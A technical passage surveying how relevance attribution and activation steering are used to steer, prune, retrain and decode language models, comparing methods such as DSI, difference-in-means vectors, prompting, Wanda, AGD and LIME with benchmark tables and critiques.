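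The paper lists about 150 concepts per model with their scores at 256 neurons, which range from 0.78 to 1.60 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.78 to 1.64 on Gemma-2-9B. The candy concept scored 1.22 on Gemma-2-2B, so a sparse intervention can add sweets to an answer that still makes sense. But the list covers less than a third of the 500 concepts and has no low scores, so it probably contains the most successful ones. Comparing these scores with another method's average over all 500 would be misleading.

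Some concepts are also easier than others. The highest-scoring concepts, comparisons on the smaller model and first-person words on the larger one, often appear in ordinary answers anyway. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a related criticism of AxBench, that its concepts are often very narrow and its instructions are a general sample not designed to test any particular concept.

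Ernst and colleagues grouped the concepts by how many neurons their interventions shared. Many groups are coherent, such as one on Gemma-2-9B that combines enthusiasm, informal address, playful sounds and expressions of surprise. Others are less coherent, such as a group of legal and financial terms on Gemma-2-2B that also includes temperature measurements.

A further 81 neurons appear in more than 80% of the interventions, so they can't represent any one concept. They may support steering in general, or they may reflect who wrote the example answers. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the answers that contain the concept, while the model under test writes those that don't. The activation differences therefore also reflect how the two models' writing styles differ, which is the same for every concept. One could check this explanation by having one model write both kinds of answers. *Towards Steering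 without Sacrifice* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini for both in its training data, because some of the methods it tests need matched pairs.

### Prompts and dense vectors

DSI changes a few activations in many layers. Most other steering methods add one dense vector, which can change every entry of the residual stream at a chosen layer.

Function vectors can steer a model on short tasks. The user averages the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts with solved examples, adds up the averages and inserts the sum while the model processes a prompt without examples. Pham and colleagues used LRP to choose the heads. Ernst and colleagues used function vectors as a baseline and compared the total size of the changes each method made. No method consistently made larger changes than the others, so the gain from refinement probably doesn't come from larger changes.

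For open-ended text, a common dense method is difference-in-means. It averages the residual-stream vectors of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it and adds a multiple of the result during generation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha z , \qquad z = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}} .$$

Amplifying a single MLP neuron, as in the candy-store example, is the same operation with $z$ set to the neuron's row. To steer with an SAE feature, $z$ is set to the feature's decoder direction.

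The table gives Wu and colleagues' scores, averaged over the two layers they tested in each model. For prompting, a language model wrote a steering prompt for each concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the instruction.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of internal vectors) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
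| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, but the dense vectors did not. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the best single-vector method scored about half as high as prompting. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models usually follow instructions better, and a fixed vector gets no comparable benefit from a larger model.

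The results also show that detecting a concept and producing it require different directions. A linear probe trained to tell whether a text contains the concept was among the best detectors, with an average ROC AUC of 0.94. But the probe's direction scored only about 0.10 for steering when Wu and colleagues added it to the residual stream. Steering was also slightly worse with the SAE feature that best detected a concept than with the feature whose label matched it. A neuron or direction that reliably signals a concept may therefore not be effective for steering.

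Newer results change some of these conclusions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reran prompting on Gemma-2-9B and reported a score of 1.079, almost exactly the original figure. The prompts averaged 93 tokens, so the benchmark's prompting baseline is more than a single short request. Trained methods seem to have more room to improve. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, and a shift adapter, a smaller trained add-on, scored 0.867. These two scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the test used different instructions and answers of 64 tokens instead of 128.

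The low SAE scores are also in dispute. Wu and colleagues attribute them partly to poor feature labels, since a mislabeled feature can't produce the concept its label names. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and uses steering to test whether a label is correct. A low score can therefore mean that the feature is mislabeled, has little effect or was steered at the wrong strength.

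#### Why a constant vector falls behind

A prompt also works by changing activations, and one can measure those changes. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) let the model write an answer with a steering prompt, then run the same answer through the model without the prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt that asks for sycophancy changes activations strongly at some token positions and hardly at all at others. A constant vector adds the same change at every position, including those where the prompt would have had little effect.

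They therefore let the strength depend on the activation at each position:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\, z .$$

The vector $z$ sets the direction, and $w$ and $b$ determine where to apply it. If $w \cdot h + b$ is −1 at one token and 3 at the next, the method adds nothing at the first and $3\alpha z$ at the second. These values can be trained to make the resulting activations match those produced by a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte can also discard answers in which the prompt failed, so the method learns only from successes and can in principle surpass the prompt.

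Their method did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, particularly among coherent answers, and compared favorably with prompting on AxBench and in steering the model's persona. This is the best evidence so far that activation steering can work as well as prompting on open-ended text. The method uses learned, token-specific steering rather than a ranking by relevance.

DSI makes the same changes at nearly every position on AxBench, so it may share the weakness of constant vectors. The repetitive answer about Ernaux's books is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A natural extension is to let each selected neuron's strength depend on the current token.

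Activation steering is worth continuing to work on because a user or a retrieved document can try to override an instruction in a prompt, and because it's hard to see how a prompt produces its effect. But for someone who simply wants a model to write about candy, asking for it is still the sensible first attempt.

### A model built with named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid the search for neurons by training a model with named concepts from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model. It generates text by filling in masked tokens within a block instead of always predicting the next token.

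Just before the final matrix, a concept module rewrites the model's internal vector as

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon .$$

Each $K_i$ is the learned direction of a named concept, and $k_i$ is its activation. Each $U_j$ is the direction of a concept that the model learns without labels, and $u_j$ is its activation. The remainder is $\varepsilon$. The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which an automatic annotator used to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

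The final matrix is linear, so a token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. A named concept contributes $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$, where $W_y$ is the token's row of the matrix. This has the same form as the relevance of an SAE feature, but it requires no propagation rules because only the final matrix lies between the concepts and the logits. Training randomly drops the remainder, which discourages reliance on it.

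To add a concept, the user scales its direction to length 1, calls the result $e_c$ and adds $\gamma e_c$ to the internal vector at every layer from a chosen one onward. The same strength can affect one concept's words much more than another's, so Madsen and colleagues set

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, e_c \cdot W_y} ,$$

where $\tau$ is the desired effect on the token that responds most. With $\tau = 5$, a direction that raises its top token's logit by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 10, and one that raises it by 2 gets a strength of 2.5. The model adds the direction at several layers, so the total effect can be larger than $\tau$.

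Removing a concept needs more care, because subtracting its direction also promotes every token that the direction opposes. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore push the internal vector away from the concept and, at the output, lower only the logits of tokens that the concept favors:

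$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e_c \cdot W_v) .$$

The same problem can occur with an ordinary neuron. Setting its activation to zero removes its contribution, but setting it far below zero promotes the tokens that its row suppresses when the activation is positive.

The exact sum covers only the step from concepts to logits, not how earlier layers activated those concepts. Part of each logit can also come from the remainder or from concepts without names. A direction added in the middle of the model still passes through nonlinear layers, so its effect on a whole answer needs the same kind of testing as DSI or a dense vector.

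The concept module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of compute, the penalty for adding the module did not grow with scale. The approach is therefore a realistic option for a developer about to train a new model, but someone working with an existing model still has to find the neurons or directions to steer.

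## Using relevance to prune, retrain or guide decoding

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Relevance can also help decide which weights to delete, which weights to protect during further training, and which of several likely tokens to choose next.

### Scoring single weights

Deleting or protecting weights requires a score for each one. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use the relevance that passes along the weight's connection:

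$$R_{w_{ij}} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

This is one term of the ε-rule, before the sum over $j$. In the first worked example, the weights 3 and −2 receive relevances of 6 and −2, the same as their inputs. In software, the score is the weight times its modified gradient, so the backward pass must compute weight gradients, which an ordinary LRP run can skip.

The pruning procedure averages these scores over a set of reference samples, ranks the weights and sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero.

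### Compressing a model

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compressed three Llama models by removing half of the weights in every row of every linear layer, without retraining. They ranked the weights within each row by the size of their relevance, using 128 samples of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Method | TinyLlama: perplexity | Accuracy | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Accuracy | Llama 3 8B: perplexity | Accuracy |
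|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 7.98 | 48.7% | 5.48 | 59.7% | 6.13 | 63.9% |
| Magnitude | 24.42 | 41.4% | 16.13 | 51.3% | 206.82 | 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 45.5% | 6.94 | 55.9% | 9.86 | 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 | 44.7% | 7.14 | 54.7% | 9.82 | 55.2% |

Wanda does slightly better than LRP on five of the six measures, whereas in the audit by Eswar and colleagues, LRP was far better than Wanda at finding whole rows to remove. These results are consistent because LRP's information about which neurons matter helps only when weights from different rows are compared. All the weights in a row feed the same neuron, so at any one token they share the factor $R_j/z_j$. Ranking them by relevance is then the same as ranking them by $|a_i w_{ij}|$, which is essentially Wanda's score.

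Over many tokens, the two scores differ because LRP adds signed values, which can cancel, while Wanda adds squares. That may be why LRP needs more data. With 8,192 samples, its perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, slightly below Wanda's 11.52. Scoring those samples takes more than 11 hours at about 5 seconds each, whereas Wanda needs about two minutes for 128 samples. LRP also used about 60 GB of memory, while Wanda used 5 GB. Wanda is therefore more practical for general compression.

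### Extracting a circuit for one task

The reference samples determine what the pruned model can still do. The procedure keeps weights that are useful for many purposes if the samples are general text, and a circuit for one task if they all come from that task.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tried this with indirect object identification on OPT-125M, a small language model. They scored its parts on 128 generated sentences, removed more and more of them, and repeated the experiment with six sets of sentences. At each method's best settings, LRP found smaller working circuits of weights than Wanda, and both did better than plain gradients. LRP worked best when weights were ranked across all layers, while Wanda worked best when they were ranked within rows, as the shared factor would suggest. No method could remove many attention heads without hurting performance.

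Such a circuit is a fixed set of weights that anyone can run on new prompts, whereas a circuit of activations may apply to only one prompt. But the sentences followed a common template, so success on them doesn't show that the circuit can do the same task in ordinary prose.

### Removing an unwanted behavior

For targeted correction, the user scores each component on general text and on samples of the unwanted behavior, then subtracts:

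$$R^{\text{diff}} = R^{\text{general}} - R^{\text{unwanted}} .$$

The components with the lowest differences go first. Here are four neurons with made-up scores:

| Neuron | General text | Toxic text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Neuron A is pruned before B, although B contributes more to toxic text, because general text also depends on B. A weakness of subtracting signed scores is that D would be pruned first because its general score is negative, although it has no relevance to toxic text. Replacing negative general scores with zero would prevent this.

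Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues collected 93 prompts to which OPT-125M gave highly toxic responses, as scored by Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They used 128 samples from C4 as general text. Removing 100 MLP neurons, about 0.3% of the total, clearly lowered average toxicity and in the best case left perplexity on WikiText-2 unchanged. Wanda and plain gradients were less effective.

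Removing about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the first MLP matrices, also made responses to 53 prompts less repetitive on average, as measured by the number of distinct tokens divided by the total. Perplexity again changed little.

Both results need further testing. The prompt-by-prompt results come from the same prompts the researchers used to choose what to remove, so they don't show how the edits work on new prompts. Perplexity can also miss serious damage. For example, the refusal edits by Eswar and colleagues hardly raised perplexity but badly damaged the model's ability to do mathematics.

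The repetition prompts mix wanted and unwanted behavior. Some, such as "The secret to success is", produce unrequested repetition, while others, such as "Repeat this:" and "Echo these words:", ask for it. Pruning may therefore remove weights that support copying on request, and a perplexity test would probably not reveal the loss. A better reference set would pair each faulty response with a similar prompt where the same ability is useful.

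### Protecting weights during further training

A model that learns several tasks in sequence often gets worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) use LRP to find the weights that earlier tasks rely on and change those weights less when training on later tasks.

They treat a linear layer as a product of activations and weights, and divide its relevance equally between the two, as in the half rule. For a layer $C = PW + B$, the weights receive

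$$R(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, W \odot \left[P^{\top}\left(\frac{R(C)}{C}\right)\right] ,$$

where $\odot$ and the division work entry by entry. In the example above, the inputs now receive 3 and −1, and so do the weights, for a total of 4.

The training procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task.
2. Score every weight on samples that this copy answers correctly. Compress the scores with a logarithm and divide them by the largest in the same matrix.
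3. Average each weight's highest scores across samples.
4. Train one model on the tasks in sequence, and multiply each weight's gradient by 1 minus its highest score on any earlier task. Negative scores count as zero.

A weight that scored 0.9 on the first task and 0.2 on the second has a multiplier of 0.1 on the third, so a gradient of 0.5 becomes 0.05.

Adam, an optimizer common in language model training, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying all of a weight's gradients by 0.1 leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. Applying the multiplier to Adam's final update instead avoids this problem.

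Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from Concept-1K and seven from TRACE, a benchmark that includes summarization, code completion and science questions. The table gives average scores over the tasks.

| Method | Concept-1K, GPT-2 | Concept-1K, Llama 3.2 3B | TRACE, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-guided training | 7.92 | 16.35 | 41.99 |
| Ordinary sequential training | 5.87 | 13.75 | 36.45 |
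| Replaying old examples | 7.57 | 13.58 | 33.36 |
| Freezing lower layers | 6.17 | 13.37 | 33.05 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.10 | 13.33 | 22.68 |

On TRACE, about four-fifths of the gain over ordinary training came from the first two tasks, which fits the intended mechanism because those tasks had the most time to be forgotten. With GPT-2, protection seems to have made the newest task harder to learn, since the last task scored 9.00, compared with 10.58 for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues write that their method was best on nine of the ten GPT-2 tasks, but their results show five wins and one tie.

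It isn't clear how much LRP contributes to these gains. The comparison lacks a control with the same multipliers assigned to random weights, which would show whether smaller updates alone help. Elastic weight consolidation also protects important weights, using squared gradients to find them, but its score of 0.10 suggests it wasn't working properly.

Another concern is that Liu and colleagues pass relevance through the attention softmax unchanged, a rule that Achtibat and colleagues found numerically unstable. If this instability produced a few extremely large values, normalization would push most other scores in the matrix toward zero, leaving the corresponding weights unprotected.

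The method also adds a separate training run for every task, plus the relevance calculations. The finished model is no slower to use.

### Choosing the next token by relevance

Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Decoding*, leave the weights and activations alone and change only the choice of token. Their method, AGD, repeats these steps for each new token:

1. Take the five most likely tokens and discard any with a probability below 5%.
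2. Run AttnLRP from the logit of each remaining candidate.
3. Add up each candidate's relevance in a chosen region, such as the instruction.
4. Write the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose the instruction requires the word "royal", and the model has written "Edinburgh is a historic city, famous for its". If "festival" has a probability of 40% and a relevance of 0.5 from the instruction, while "royal" has a probability of 10% and a relevance of 3, AGD chooses "royal". AGD can also help with prohibitions, because a forbidden word tends to receive negative relevance from the instruction that forbids it.

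#### Following instructions

The main test used prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a required keyword or a maximum length. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every constraint, and a quality score from GPT-4o for those answers. Context-aware decoding, the strongest baseline, amplifies the difference between the logits with and without the instruction.

| Decoding method | Llama 3.1 8B: met | Quality | Qwen 2.5 7B: met | Quality | Gemma 3 4B: met | Quality |
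|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 66.0 | 81.3 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 73.9 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 81.0 | 73.2 |
| AGD at every token | 79.1 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| AGD when uncertain | 74.5 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 81.4 |
| AGD with gradient times input | 70.8 | 81.8 | 65.6 | 74.8 | 80.6 | 86.6 |

AGD improves compliance but usually lowers quality. In one test, the model had to write a riddle about embroidery without commas, using the words "afternoon" and "distressed". Ordinary decoding left out "distressed". AGD included both words but wrote one long run-on sentence.

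Applying AGD only when the model is uncertain reduces this problem. Komorowski and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities and set the threshold so that about one token in five exceeded it. With this version, the answer to the riddle met every constraint and stayed grammatical. This version also beat context-aware decoding on both measures in all three models.

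LRP's advantage over gradient times input depends on the measure. LRP gives better compliance, but the product of compliance and quality is 57.9 for both methods on Llama when they act at every token. Quality scores cover only answers that met the constraints, so a method with lower compliance may be graded on easier prompts.

#### Answering from a passage or from memory

When a question comes with a passage, the region can be that passage. This raised Llama 3.1's recall from 52.4% to 59.8% on HotpotQA, from 83.5% to 87.9% on Natural Questions and from 89.4% to 91.4% on TriviaQA. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

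For questions without a passage, the region was a set of attention heads that recall facts, like those Kahardipraja and colleagues identified. Recall rose by 5 percentage points on HotpotQA and 1 point on TriviaQA, but fell by 0.6 points on Natural Questions. Relying more on stored knowledge doesn't help when that knowledge is missing or wrong.

#### Added cost per token

Each candidate requires its own backward pass, so AGD adds at most five passes per token. Across the settings Komorowski and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1, the average was about 2.5 or lower. When one token has a probability above 95%, no other token can reach 5%, so there is only one candidate.

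A backward pass is slow compared with ordinary generation, which reuses stored keys and values and processes only the newest token. Relevance has to pass back through the whole context to reach the instruction. By the earlier operation count for Llama 3.1 8B, two candidates add about a third of a second when the context has 1,000 tokens, while generating the token normally might take 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. Acting on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens reduces the average added time by less than four-fifths, because those tokens tend to have the most candidates.

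### Shifting relevance toward an image or sound

A model that answers questions about images can describe objects that aren't there, perhaps because it relies too much on familiar word patterns. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* presents LIME, a method meant to correct this, which is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

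Unlike AGD, LIME changes activations. For each new token, it adds small adjustments to the keys and values in every layer and optimizes them for a few steps. It then discards them before the next token. The optimization minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

Here $P$ is the set of image or audio tokens, $k$ runs over all input tokens, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the first term distinguishes between relevance values. The first term moves relevance from the text to the image or audio. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes changes to the next-token probabilities.

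#### Fewer false objects

On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best earlier methods reached about 87%. When the model described images in detail, the share of captions with at least one false object fell from 52% to 42.7%. But the captions mentioned fewer of the objects present, with recall falling from 75.2% to 72%. The recall of another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, rose from 64.3% to 68.7%.

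LIME also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about randomly chosen sounds from 56.2% to 63.4%. A method that contrasts outputs with and without the audio reached 59.5%.

A control experiment changed which tokens gained or lost relevance and kept the other settings fixed. It used only questions about objects that were present:

| Tokens | Direction of change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83.2% |
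| Random tokens | Raise relevance | 83.4% |
| All image tokens | Raise relevance | 90.4% |
| The object's region | Raise relevance | 92.1% |
| All image tokens | Lower relevance | 82.7% |
| The object's region | Lower relevance | 79.8% |

Random changes made almost no difference, so the gain depends on which tokens receive the relevance. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on these questions, but a bias toward "yes" can't explain the improvement on the full benchmark, which also asks about absent objects.

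LIME optimizes relevance directly, so independent evidence that the model used the image properly has to come from its answers rather than from a higher share of relevance on the image.

#### Added cost per token

LIME is slow because optimizing relevance requires differentiating through the backward pass that computes it. Seven optimization steps cut LLaVA's speed from 3.02 to 0.32 tokens per second, adding about 2.8 seconds per token. Five steps added about 1.9 seconds. Peak memory rose from 26 to 35 GB in both cases. With seven steps, a 150-token caption would take nearly eight minutes instead of 50 seconds.

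On POPE's random questions, LIME reached 90.3% with seven steps and 88.8% with five. MemVR, an earlier method that changes hidden representations, reached 88.5% and slowed generation by only about 4%. MemVR is therefore a better first choice unless one or two more percentage points of accuracy justify much slower generation.

### Choosing where to intervene

| Method | What it changes | How to undo it | Cost in use | How failure shows |
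|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning and correction | Weights, permanently | Restore the saved weights | No added cost per token | Abilities disappear, often outside the tests |
| LRP-guided training | How far weights move in training | Return to an earlier checkpoint | No added cost per token | Old tasks decline, or new ones are learned poorly |
| AGD | The choice of token | Switch it off and regenerate the text | Up to five backward passes per token | Awkward text, or a region that misleads the model |
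| LIME | Keys and values, for one token | Switch it off and regenerate the text | 1.9 to 2.8 seconds per token on LLaVA | Slow answers, or captions that omit real objects |

Editing the weights is better for a fault that affects many users, because the calculation happens only once. Scoring 128 long samples took about 11 minutes on TinyLlama, while on the larger LLaVA, LIME adds that much delay after about 230 tokens. But if an edit removes an ability, the loss may go unnoticed until someone needs it, so an edited model needs broad testing before release, and the original weights should stay available.

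Decoding methods suit requirements that change from one request to the next, such as a required format or a particular source document. The user can inspect the answer and, if the text is poor, rerun the prompt without the intervention. But if the right token isn't among the candidates, AGD can't help, and the user has to change the prompt, the activations or the weights.
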